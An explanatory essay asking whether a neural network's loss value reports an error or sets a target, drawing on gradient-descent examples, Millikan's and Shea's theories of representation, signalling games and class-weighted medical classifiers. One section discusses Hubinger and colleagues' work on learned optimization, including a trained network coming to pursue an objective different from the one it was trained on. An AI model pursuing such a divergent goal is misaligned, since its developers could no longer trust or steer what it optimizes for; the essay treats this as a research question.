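# Does a loss value describe an error or prescribe a target?

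## What is a loss value, and what is in dispute about it?

A loss value is a number that a program calculates while training a neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers. The number grows with the distance between the network's output and the training data's answer for that input, and it is zero when the two agree.

Textbooks usually introduce the loss as a measure of error and soon afterwards say that training should make it small. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson in its introductory machine-learning course, says that loss "describes how wrong a model's predictions are" and that the goal of training is to minimize it. It is not clear whether a loss value is like a thermometer reading, which reports a temperature, like a thermostat setting, which fixes the temperature that the heating is to reach, or like neither. The answer depends partly on what happens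 during training.

### One step of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Different weights give different outputs for the same input. In supervised training, somebody has assembled a set of inputs and attached an answer, called a label, to each one. In *Linear Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, each input is the floor area and age of a house, and the label is the price for which the house sold. The chapter also calls the label a "target", so even the standard vocabulary is not quite neutral, since the word suggests that a fact about a past sale is something to hit.

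A separate piece of code, the training program, runs the network and changes its weights. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch* divides this work into four steps, which are the same for every deep network in the book. The program first passes an input through the network to get an output. It then applies the loss function, a rule that turns the output and the label into one number. Next, it computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Last, it changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the steps.

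A network with a single weight, w, is enough to show all of this. It multiplies its input by that weight:

output = w × x

Let w start at 1, and let the training data contain one input, x = 2, with the label 6. The output is 1 × 2 = 2. The residual, which is the output minus the label, is 2 − 6 = −4, so the output was too low. The loss function squares the residual, so the loss value is 16. The gradient is 2 × residual × x = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. A negative gradient means the loss would fall if w rose.

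The program now multiplies the gradient by a step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weight: 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. With the new weight, the output is 3.6 and the loss value is 5.76.

| | w | output | residual | loss value | gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 1 | 2 | −4 | 16 | −16 |
| after one step | 1.8 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| after ten steps | 2.988 | 5.976 | −0.024 | 0.0006 | −0.097 |

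(It is a coincidence of the starting numbers that 16 and −16 differ only in sign, as the second row shows.) Each step reduces the residual by two fifths, so w approaches 3 and the output approaches 6 without reaching them. This works because the steps are small, a condition that *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states for gradient descent in general. With a step size of 0.3, w would jump from 1 to 5.8, the output would be 11.6, and the loss would rise to 31.36.

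### What "the loss" refers to

People use "the loss" for at least four things in a case like this, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The loss function is a mathematical rule that subtracts the label from the output and squares the result. It stays the same throughout training. The input and label are also fixed, so the loss can be written as a function of the weight alone, (2w − 6)², a parabola whose lowest point is at w = 3. The programmer could have picked another rule. Dive into Deep Learning halves the square to simplify the calculus, which would make the first loss value 8. Using the absolute value of the residual would make it 4. Halving doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss, but some other choices do. The textbook places twenty points on a line of slope 2 and changes one label to 10,000, as a typing error might. The slope with the lowest squared loss is then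 22.88, while the slope with the lowest absolute loss is still 2.00.

The loss value is the number the loss function returns at one step, such as 16 at the start or 5.76 after one weight update. The dispute is mainly about this number.

Computing a loss value is also a physical event, in which circuits carry out the subtraction and squaring and leave a pattern of bits in memory. In Dive into Deep Learning's training run, a single line of code does this for up to 32 examples at a time, and the line runs 320 times over ten passes through 1,000 examples. The machine can compute a different loss function from the one the programmer intended. The textbook describes a bug in which two arrays have different shapes, so the code subtracts every label in the batch from every output instead of subtracting each label from its own output. No error message appears, and the loss falls smoothly to about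 7.8, whereas correct code would bring it to about 0.00005.

Finally, "the loss" often means a total or an average over many examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses "loss" for the difference on one example and "total loss" for the whole batch. If the training data held a second example, with input 1 and label 4, the starting weight would give individual losses of 16 and 9 and an average of 12.5. Even the lowest achievable average can be above zero. *Supervised learning as loss minimization*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, fits a line to three points, two of which share the input 2 but have the labels 4 and 3. The best line passes between them at 3.5 and has an average squared loss of 0.1667. "The average loss" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the average on the data used for fitting or the expected loss on everything the same process could produce.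 People want to make the expected loss small, but usually nobody can compute it.

Discussions of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, use both the mathematical and the physical sense and add two more. People say that a loss function "represents" a goal or "is aligned with" one, and that a trained model "wants" low loss. Both ways of speaking are loose. Wanting low loss could mean wanting a small number in a certain memory location or wanting predictions that match the labels, and these would lead to very different behaviour. It is also unclear how a loss function represents a goal. The code for a squared-error loss contains a subtraction and a squaring, and it is not obvious what else to look for. Some people in the field would stop saying that a loss function represents a goal and talk only about how particular loss computations change a network. Others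 would keep such terms as placeholders for a problem that nobody has yet stated well.

The function, the value, the event and the average can all be identified in the training run, and these two usages do not refer to anything further. Anyone who claims that one of the four represents a goal needs to argue for it.

### Inventory or shopping list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention* contains the standard illustration of the difference between describing and directing. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But suppose the list has butter on it and the man has bought margarine. If it is the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, and he cannot fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine". If it is the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, and changing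 the word fixes it.

Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) retells the story with a single list of groceries that could serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive because it represents what is to be done. If it does not match what is in the bag, the contents of the bag are wrong. The inventory is descriptive because it represents what is the case, so a mismatch means that the list is wrong.

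The marks on the paper are the same whether the list describes or prescribes, so something else must determine which it does. Millikan and, later, Nicholas Shea look for it in the functions of the systems that produce and use a representation. A simpler approach is to see which one people change when the list and the basket don't match. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the detective changes the list, whereas the shopper would change the basket.

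Sobel and Copp (2001) challenge that test in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. They distinguish a normative reading of direction of fit, about whether the mental state or the world ought to change when the two don't match, from a causal reading, about which of them tends to change. They argue that neither reading can explain what makes a mental state a belief or a desire. One of their cases is a fair-weather football fan whose desire that her team do well disappears when the team starts losing. It is a desire even though it gives way to contrary facts, much as a belief ought to.

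Training gives some reason for the same caution, because a single step could support either reading. When the output and label disagree, the program changes the weights, and therefore the output, but leaves the label alone. The label seems to work like a shopping list, which sets what should go in the cart. But the loss value goes from 16 to 5.76 as the output changes, much as an inventory is updated to match what is in stock.

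### Four readings of the number 16

Suppose that the program has just computed 16. What, if anything, does the number represent?

The loss value might describe how far off the output was, or more exactly, it might mean that the squared difference between output and label is 16. That is true in the example. If a faulty circuit had left 15 in memory, the description would be false, and the fault would lie with the number. The description doesn't include whether the output was too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign, as every method in Google's lesson does in some way. An output of 10 would also have produced 16.

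The content might instead be directive, an instruction to make the loss smaller. A directive representation has a satisfaction condition, which is the state of affairs that would fulfil it. Here, that condition is any lower loss value. One training step fulfils it by reducing the loss to 5.76, but a fall to 15.9 would have fulfilled it too.

A more demanding directive reading is "output 6". After ten steps the output is 5.976, so strictly speaking the instruction is still unfulfilled. Anyone who favours this reading also has to explain where the 6 comes from, because nobody could recover it from 16 alone.

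Both directive readings face a difficulty that Anscombe's shopping list does not. The world matches the list once the groceries it names are in the bag, but it already matches a loss of 16 while the output is still wrong. If 16 were read simply as a shopping list, it would be an instruction to keep the loss at 16, which nobody wants. A defender of a directive reading therefore has to add either a standing "less than this" or the label itself, and explain why that addition can be attributed to the number.

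The remaining possibility is that 16 has no content. The energy in a stretched spring also grows with the square of the distance from its rest position, and the spring pulls back toward that position, yet few people would say that the energy describes the spring's displacement or prescribes its return. On this view, the loss value is likewise just a quantity in a causal process, and the ideas of error and target come from the people who wrote the program.

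A number could also have descriptive and directive content together, as Millikan thinks some animal signals do.

### Does computing a loss amount to having a goal?

AI safety researchers do draw conclusions from how a loss is used in training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible weights and improve them by some objective. In this vocabulary, a system's goal is what it optimizes for, so a training program has a goal because of how it works internally, regardless of the results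 it produces.

This view is attractive partly because it rules out trivial attributions of goals. An observer can describe almost anything as pursuing something, even a bottle cap as pursuing the behaviour of a bottle cap, unless the system must contain an objective. A training program also seems to meet this requirement better than most candidates. Anyone can read the loss function in the code, and the program evaluates it at every step, whatever use it then makes of the value. If a programmer swaps one loss function for another, training may produce quite different weights, as the case of the corrupted label suggests. Someone persuaded by this may conclude that a process which explicitly computes a loss thereby represents a goal, and that the loss value expresses the goal at each step.

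Much then depends on what "represented" means. Hubinger and colleagues mainly ask whether a trained network could itself come to run a search, with an objective that differs from the one used to select it. They can pursue that question without a theory of what makes a piece of code represent a goal rather than just play a part in a calculation. Even if a loss function does represent a goal, a loss value may not, just as a school's marking scheme may express what the school wants from its pupils while the mark on one exam paper may only record a result.

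The word also matters for their other distinctions. They call the problem of aligning the loss function with the programmers' intended goal "outer alignment". This is easy to understand if a loss function has a goal as its content, because one can then compare the two goals. If it is only a rule for squaring differences, somebody has to explain what is being compared.

A related debate is about which systems are agents. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not, although both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. In reinforcement learning, the training signal is a reward for what the system does. Butlin's thesis is about the trained systems, so someone who accepts it can still affirm or deny that the program that trains them has a goal. The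 one-weight example makes the network and the training program easy to distinguish, because after the first step the network multiplies its input by 1.8, and only the training program ever handles the 6 or the 16.

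## What makes a representation descriptive, directive or both?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a representation means by the functions of the systems that make or use it. On this approach, whether a loss value of 16 reports an error or sets a target depends on its function, so the first question is in what sense a number can have a function.

### Functions and mistakes

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to Millikan, the proper function of a type of thing is whatever past things of that type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced. Past hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to have offspring with hearts. The noise made no difference to how many hearts there are now.

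Something can therefore have a function even if it fails to perform it most of the time. Eyelids close whenever an object comes too near the eye, and Millikan points out that they may do so uselessly many times for every time they keep something out. Yet animals have the reflex because of the few blinks that are useful.

This tolerance of failure matters because a theory of content has to explain how representations can be false, and functions help explain this. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and other beavers flee. Slapping spread among beavers because it got them away from danger, so a slap set off by a harmless drifting log is a false alarm. If a representation simply meant whatever caused it, that slap would mean something like "danger or a drifting log", which is true, and no slap could ever be a false alarm. Calling it an error when a faulty circuit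 leaves 15 in memory also depends on a function, because it assumes that the circuit had the job of producing 16.

Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* sets out the usual version of the theory, in which a producer makes each representation in response to some cue and a consumer responds to the representation by doing something useful. The producer and consumer can be parts of the same animal. Red-backed salamanders, for example, have one mechanism that produces an internal signal in response to the smell of predators such as garter snakes, and another that responds to the signal by reducing foraging. In this theory, the signal means that a predator is nearby, rather than that the smell is present, because an explanation of how the foraging mechanism has done its job has to mention the predator. Foraging less helped past salamanders only when a predator was nearby, and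 at other times it left them with less food.

Philosophers in this tradition call that a Normal explanation. It covers the occasions when a thing did its job, however rare they were, and the capital N distinguishes this sense of "Normal" from "usual". Content comes from the least detailed Normal explanation. A complete account of how hearts circulate blood would mention that gravity stayed constant, and if content came from accounts that detailed, the salamander's signal would represent gravity too.

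There is an obvious worry about applying any of this to a loss value. A training run may produce a number that no program has ever computed before, and a number with no history would seem to have no function. Millikan answers a parallel worry about new beliefs with the case of a chameleon. Its skin contains a mechanism for matching the surroundings. If the animal settles on an unusual background, it may turn a colour that no chameleon has ever had, and that colour still has the function of hiding it from predators, because hiding the animal is what the mechanism is for. A new loss value could get a function from the code that computes it in the same way. (Natural selection did not write the code, so anyone who applies the theory here also owes an account of how designers give things functions.)

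### Outcomes and preconditions

On Millikan's definition, a representation is directive when it has the function of guiding whatever uses it to produce its satisfaction condition. A blueprint guides builders in this way. Desires are also directive, because they have sometimes led to their own fulfilment and this helps explain why creatures still form them. They count as directive even if people fail to fulfil most of them and nobody can fulfil a desire to square the circle.

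The definition of a descriptive representation is less direct, because it refers to a condition that must hold for the representation's users to do their own jobs as designed, not to a function of the representation itself. For example, the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet may help somebody keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. Each use goes as it should only if the umbrella is there. If the closet is empty, the person may still keep dry because a neighbour happens to pass with an umbrella, but then the belief did not help in the way that beliefs are meant to.

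So the satisfaction condition of a directive is an outcome, while the truth condition of a description is a precondition. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the same difference in terms of who must make the sign and the world match. The producer of a description must make a sign that matches the world, whereas the consumer of a directive must make the world match the sign. In Anscombe's story, the detective has the producer's task and the shopper has the consumer's.

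The fair-weather football fan is less of a problem for this test than for one based on whether the representation or the world changes. Her desire is short-lived, but it still comes from a system whose function is to form desires and, when circumstances allow, move her to fulfil them.

### The hen's food call

A hen that finds food makes a characteristic call, and her chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes, plausibly, that natural selection preserved the call for this effect alone. The call's function is therefore to bring the chicks to the food, and its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat". But the chicks get fed by coming only if there is food where the hen is calling. That precondition gives the call descriptive content as well, roughly "here's food now".

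The description in a hen's food call can be true or false regardless of whether the chicks follow the directive. If she has found food but the chicks stay where they are, the description is true and the directive is unfulfilled. If she calls where there is no food and they come running, the description is false, even though they have done as much of what the call directs as they can.

Millikan rejects treating the call as two messages joined by "and", because an animal would already have to be capable of practical inference to use either message alone. Practical inference is reasoning from what one wants and believes to what one should do. A pure description is no use to an animal until the animal combines it with a goal. A chick that received only "here's food" would have to form a belief about the food, retrieve a desire to eat, conclude that it should go there, and then act on that conclusion.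 To use a pure directive, the animal would have to combine it with facts about how to carry it out.

The call needs none of this because it leads directly to action. If the food is somewhere else, the call comes from there and the chicks go there. A chick would be doing something more advanced if it could learn from the call that there is food by the fence, remember it, and use it hours later when it got hungry. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations (named after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories) more primitive than beliefs and desires. Evolution would have produced these specialised kinds later, much as it often turns one multipurpose structure into several dedicated ones.

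Another of Millikan's examples, the dance a honeybee uses to lead other bees to nectar, is less clear-cut. Bees seem to have a mental map of their surroundings, and the dance makes them mark the nectar on it. If a bee only ever uses that mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. But bees ignore a dance that locates nectar where their experience has shown a large body of water. They seem to check the dance against what they already know, so even in a bee the path from signal to action may not be completely direct.

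The descriptive and directive contents of the hen's call differ, but in other representations they can be the same. According to Millikan, human intentions are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too. My intention to leave at six guides me to leave then, and it also lets me plan my evening around having left. A second representation of the same future would waste space in the brain, so evolution could have put the first to another use. The order "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" also produces the behaviour and sets up the expectation of it. If a loss value describes how far off an output was and also directs the program to reduce the loss, it is more like the hen's call than like an intention, because it describes one thing and directs another.

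### Definitions without a consumer

A hen is easy to tell from her chicks, but in a brain or a computer it can be hard to say which part is the consumer, because a state may feed into several others, which feed into more. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a version of teleosemantics that does not rely on a consumer.

Shea starts with what a system as a whole achieves. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across varying circumstances, and that evolution, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised. An inner state, R, can represent some condition, C, if the two correlate and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. The explanation has to use the correlation with C itself, without going by way of R's correlation with something else. Shea calls such an explanation "unmediated".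 (He gives parallel definitions for maps and other representations whose structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.)

What remains is to ask how C comes into the explanation:

- R has the directive content "produce C" if R's producing C is part of the explanation.
- R has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of the explanation, and that part does not depend on R's producing C.

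A rough way to apply this is to ask whether there would be any point in having R if C were already the case. There would be none if R were a directive, whereas a description is meant for exactly that situation.

Shea thinks that states that the world causes are often descriptive and states that cause behaviour are often directive, but that these causal roles cannot define the two kinds. Suppose that patches of light set off a cell in a frog's eye, and that flies turn up because the light attracts them. The cell could still represent the location of flies, although no fly caused it to fire, because the presence of flies explains how the frog gets fed.

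Without its last clause, the descriptive definition would count every successful directive as a description of its own success. For example, an organism might have an inner state with the content "get sugar" that leads it to get sugar. Getting sugar is part of why the mechanism survived, so the definition would count the state as a description of the organism getting sugar.

Some directives also describe, and Shea's best example is a motor command. When your brain issues a command to hold your right arm out horizontally, other motor systems tense muscles in your legs and pelvis so that the raised arm doesn't pull you off balance. They do this before your senses can detect that the arm has moved, relying on the command as a sign that the arm will soon be up. The command therefore directs the arm to rise and, for the systems that keep you balanced, describes it as raised.

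The command causes the arm to rise, but Shea argues that the clause doesn't exclude it, because the balancing muscles don't depend on this causal role. They would work equally well with a signal that detected some other sign of the rising arm and had no part in raising it. The test for a second, descriptive content is therefore whether the part that relies on the state would still work if a mere detector replaced it.

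A state can give rise to a description without being descriptive itself. In some models of motor control, the brain transforms a command into a separate prediction of sensory input. Shea treats the prediction as descriptive and the command as purely directive. In monkeys choosing by the colour or the motion of a display, he likewise finds one state that describes the display and another that directs the choice, with no pushmi-pullyu representation. So a number in a program may not itself represent everything the program later computes from it.

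The two accounts agree about the simple cases, including the bee dance. They also agree that a directive brings about an outcome that explains success, while a description depends on a condition that holds anyway. Shea's version is stricter in one respect, because it requires R to correlate with C, not just that C happened to hold when things went well.

### Rival tests

Several other tests come from the study of signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention. In the simplest game, the world is in one of two states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals, and a receiver who sees only the signal performs one of two acts. Both do well if the act suits the state. Once they settle into a system, each signal goes with one state and one act, so it could equally mean "this is the state" or "do this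 act". Lewis had already noticed this, and Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes such signals as hybrids of assertions and directives.

Kevin Zollman proposed distinguishing indicative (descriptive) signals from imperative (directive) ones by how much information they carry about the state and the act. A signal is imperative if it carries perfect information about the act and less than perfect information about the state, and indicative if the reverse holds (Chen, 2025, *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*).

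Zollman's game has two receivers who must do different things. Suppose Ann should go left and Ben right when the wind is in the east, and they should swap when it is in the west. The sender could shout "east" to both. Anyone who overhears this knows the wind, but can't tell which way a hearer will go without knowing whether it is Ann or Ben. The sender could instead shout "left" to one and "right" to the other. Somebody who knows only that a hearer got "left" knows what that hearer will do but not where the wind is, because one of them gets "left" in either wind. So "east" counts as descriptive and "left" as directive, as one would want.

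The results are less happy when the asymmetry comes from mistakes. Take the simple game again, with two equally likely states, and suppose that the sender gives the wrong signal a tenth of the time in each. The receiver always does the act that goes with the signal. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so the signal carries 1 bit about the act. About the state it carries less. Once the signal has arrived, there is still a nine-in-ten chance of one state and a one-in-ten chance of the other, which leaves an uncertainty of

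−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

The initial uncertainty was 1 bit, so the signal carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits, of information about the state. By Zollman's test, it is an imperative. If the receiver makes the mistakes instead, the numbers swap and the signal becomes an indicative.

| | bits about the state | bits about the act | result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
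| nobody makes mistakes | 1 | 1 | neither |
| sender wrong a tenth of the time | 0.53 | 1 | imperative |
| receiver wrong a tenth of the time | 1 | 0.53 | indicative |

On this account, if a hen calls over bare ground one time in ten and her chicks always come, her call is a pure directive. Her calls over bare ground would then not be false, because they would not be descriptions. The errors that made the call a directive would no longer count as errors, which is a bad result for a theory that has to allow for misrepresentation. Shea makes a related objection. He expects descriptions to correlate more closely with inputs and directives with outputs, but he thinks it is a mistake to base the distinction on this. The motor command shows why, since it correlates closely with an arm movement but also describes that movement to the systems that keep the body upright. Information is useful evidence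 of whether a representation is descriptive or directive, but it doesn't settle the question.

Lewis called a signal an imperative if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver does it, and an indicative if the sender passes on the facts and the receiver works out what to do. Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) builds the choice of who deliberates into the game, so that the players succeed only when the right one does. In Chen's illustration, a predator overhead leaves the receiver no time to think, so the sender has to decide that the receiver should hide in a bush. If the predator is further off, the sender can report it and let the receiver pick a suitable tree.

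This captures something about commands between people, but Zollman objected that the signals in Huttegger's game still carry perfect information about both states and acts. Franke objected that linguists do not identify imperatives by asking whether anybody deliberated, although Chen notes that this objection is weaker against a model that also covers animals. Shea objected that in simple systems it is hard to see what would count as deliberating. This is the serious objection for a training program, which carries out fixed steps. If "automatic" just means "without deliberation", then every number that affects what the program does next is a directive, including the step size, and the test no longer distinguishes one such number from another.

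Chen offers a variant that does not depend on deliberation. In his game a message has two parts, and the receiver can also see a fact that the sender can't. Sometimes the message alone determines the right act, and sometimes the receiver has to combine it with that fact. One part of the message can come to mark which situation it is, much as English grammar distinguishes "The door is closed" from "Close the door". In simulations, players who learned to signal perfectly arrived at such a system about a third of the time. Chen accepts that one could also read the marker as a report of one more fact, in which case the game has no imperatives. Even so, one can reasonably ask whether a signal by itself determines what its receiver does.

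Dickie (2015), whose view Shea discusses, holds that a system has directive content only if it is disposed to bring about a condition C and is sensitive to whether C obtains, so that the behaviour stops when the system detects C. For example, a shopper stops looking for butter once there is butter in the basket. This requirement fits full-blown goals well, and stopping at the right moment is good evidence of a goal. But it is demanding, since the system needs both a directive and a description of C, and a way to compare them, as in a comparator mechanism. A simple motor command can direct an arm to rise even if nothing checks afterwards whether it did. Millikan's later work uses the same feature more modestly, to distinguish pure directives from pushmi-pullyu representations. That seems closer to the truth, though Shea thinks that even a pure directive can do without it.

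### Is every representation also directive?

Artiga has a more basic objection to the way Millikan's theory assigns directive content. He argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations necessarily are.

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer.
2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect, and the least detailed explanation of how it has done so mentions some state of the world.
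3. The representation describes that state, because this is how the theory defines descriptive content.
4. The representation also has the job of getting the consumer to produce the effect, so it directs the consumer to produce it.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. This conflicts with the view, held by Millikan and others, that some human beliefs only describe and some desires only direct. It also undermines a main reason for favoring pushmi-pullyu representations, which seemed to explain where pure directives came from. If nothing can have one kind of content without the other, evolution cannot have separated them. Someone might then prefer what Artiga calls the Simple Account, on which simple representations only describe.

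Artiga uses imaginary beavers to answer the obvious reply that beliefs don't make people do anything in particular. On hearing a tail slap, some beavers hide, some run, some attack the predator, some guard the burrow, and some stop to think. A defender of the theory will still want the slap to mean danger, because danger made each of these responses useful. But to say so, the defender has to pick out a set of responses that the slap has the function of producing. By step 4, the slap then also has a directive content: hide, run, attack, guard the burrow, or think.

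Shea replies that this "or" content explains nothing. That a beaver did one of five things does not explain how it escaped, or why hiding became a stable response to slaps. Systems are also unlikely to be able to exploit correlations with long disjunctions. And long disjunctions would give very different representations the same directive content, since a belief about umbrellas and a belief about trains would both direct a person to do something from the same enormous range of actions. Shea adds that Millikan can say much the same, because her directive contents come from the most immediate Normal explanation of the behaviour, which is unlikely to include a long disjunction.

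Millikan replied in a comment that her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates to 2023. She rejects Artiga's conclusion, which she says rests on misunderstandings of her position and omits central parts of it. The wording of the definitions gives her some support. In Millikan's 1995 definition, a directive guides its users to produce its own satisfaction condition, but in step 4, a representation directs whatever effect it has the job of producing. The umbrella belief's jobs include helping someone keep dry, but its content concerns the closet, and nobody uses the belief to get the umbrella into the closet.

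That does not fully answer the argument. The 1995 paper assumes the notion of a satisfaction condition and moves directly from effect to directive content. On its account, the hen's call directs the chicks to come because bringing them is the only effect that explains the call. Something has to block the same inference for the umbrella belief. The best candidate is the requirement that only one effect explain the representation, together with the fact that the chicks' movements vary systematically with the calls. Different beliefs about where the umbrella is do not lead to different actions in such a regular way, because what a person does also depends on what else they believe and want.

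One can also accept the argument and reject Millikan's theory of content instead of pushmi-pullyu representations. Artiga leaves open which of the two to reject. The reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations was that chicks get to food without making inferences, and that reason doesn't depend on how Millikan defines content. But anyone who rejects her theory gives up the definitions that assigned two contents to the call, and needs new ones. They may also wonder whether something that takes no part in inference is more than a borderline case of representation, and the same doubt would apply to a loss value.

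Shea's reply seems the strongest. It blocks step 4 by requiring a directive content to be a specific outcome that explains success, which is a reasonable requirement for any content. But it leaves the boundary between directive and non-directive representations unclear. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light goes on, but only when it is hungry, has two possible responses to the light. Artiga reports that the rat's representation of the light would still usually count as pushmi-pullyu. Nobody has said how many possible responses a representation can have before it stops being directive. Even so, a loss value is not directive merely because the program does something after computing it.

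### What to ask about a loss value

The accounts above suggest these questions:

1. Does the number have a job? Some effect of computing loss values should explain why programs go on computing them, and a wrong value should count as a failure.
2. What uses the number, and does that use depend on its being right? If training would go equally well with a false value in its place, its accuracy does not explain the success of training.
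3. Does the number help to bring about some specific condition, and does this explain why training works? "Something changes" is not specific enough.
4. Would a mere detector do as well? If so, whatever relies on the number is using it as a description.
5. Is the number enough by itself to settle what happens next, or does the program have to combine it with something else?
6. Does the activity stop when the program detects that the condition obtains? A yes would support a directive reading, though a no would not rule it out.

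## Does the loss value report an error?

It is natural to read the one-weight network's loss of 16 as a report of how far the output was from the label. Anyone who knows the loss function can take the square root and learn that the output missed by 4.

Calling squared error a "distance" is slightly loose, because stopping partway can lower the total, which can't happen with a true distance. Going straight from 2 to 6 scores 16, while stopping at 4 scores 4 for each half, or 8 in total. This does little harm to the descriptive reading, since a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks still measures temperature. Averaging loses more information, because an average loss of 12.5 over two examples could come from misses of 4 and 3, or from one miss of 5 and one perfect output.

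### Cross-entropy

Networks that classify inputs usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy. Such a network assigns a probability to each class. If the label is a single class, the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to that class. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.386, a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

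How the network divides the remaining 0.75 among the wrong answers doesn't affect the loss. If the picture shows a cat, a network that gives 0.25 to each of four animals, including "cat", has a loss of 1.386. A network that gives 0.25 to "cat" and 0.75 to "dog" has the same loss, although only this second network gives a wrong answer the highest probability.

A label can also be a set of probabilities, known as a soft label. If eight out of ten doctors see pneumonia in an X-ray, the label might be 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for its absence. The general formula, which Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give for any distribution q over the classes, is

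cross-entropy = −Σ q × log p

where p is the network's probability for a class and the sum runs over all classes. A network that outputs exactly 0.8 and 0.2 has matched the label perfectly, and its loss is −(0.8 × ln 0.8) − (0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. No output can score lower. With an ordinary label, a loss of 0.50 would mean that the network gave the labelled class a probability of only 0.61.

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the label q and the divergence of the output p from that label. The entropy, −Σ q × log q, measures how uncertain the label is and does not depend on the network. The divergence, Σ q × log(q/p), is zero exactly when the output matches the label.

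| output | cross-entropy | entropy of the label | divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only the divergence could report an error, but the training program normally computes the sum. Even the divergence isn't quite a distance, because it depends on the direction of measurement. Swapping the output and the label in the last row changes it from 0.67 to 0.70.

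The same minimum appears with ordinary labels when the inputs don't determine the answer. Imagine ten X-rays that a network cannot tell apart, eight of them from patients with pneumonia. Its average loss is lowest when it outputs 0.8 for all ten. The loss is then 0.22 on each of the eight and 1.61 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.50. Calling the 1.61 an error would be odd, since 0.8 was the right probability given what the network could detect. So the descriptive reading should be that the loss describes how an output relates to a label, not whether the network made a mistake.

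### Class weights and penalties

Programmers can also make some mistakes count more than others. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so a programmer may multiply the loss by a larger number, called a class weight, for X-rays that show the disease. (Class weights are part of the loss function and are separate from the weights inside the network.) Suppose the class weights are 0.99 for pneumonia and 0.01 for its absence, and the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.25. The loss is 1.372 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.014 if not. The output is equally far from the label in both cases, but the first loss is 99 times the second.

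Caplin, Martin and Marx tested how such weights affect a real classifier in *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They retrained CheXNeXt, a network for detecting chest diseases, on 112,120 X-rays, about 1.3% of them labeled "pneumonia". They set the class weight for pneumonia at 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99, and the weight for its absence so that the two summed to 1. For each setting, they trained hundreds of networks on different parts of the data, then averaged the scores the networks gave to images they had not trained on.

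The scores shifted almost exactly as the mathematics predicts. If an X-ray has a probability γ of showing pneumonia and the class weight is β, the score with the lowest expected loss is

βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ)

With equal weights (β = 0.5), the score that minimizes expected loss is the true probability, γ. With β = 0.99, the best score for an X-ray with a one-in-ten chance of pneumonia is 0.92. That score has an expected loss of 0.03, while the accurate score of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.23. In the journal version of the study, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) warn that scores from training with such heavy weighting are extremely misleading about the likelihood of pneumonia. The less accurate probability has the lower loss here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loss value simply measures error.

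The study also measured each group of networks with all three loss functions, after converting the scores to suit the function in use:

| class weight in the measuring loss | trained with 0.7 | trained with 0.9 | trained with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| 0.9 | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 0.99 | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The loss falls by almost two thirds down each column, although the networks have learned exactly the same thing, so a loss value means little unless you know which function produced it. Even when measured with a weight of 0.99, the networks trained with that weight did slightly worse than those trained with 0.7. The differences are well under 1%, but Caplin and colleagues found them too consistent to attribute to chance. They could account for them by treating the algorithm as if it faced an extra, hidden penalty for learning some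 things rather than others.

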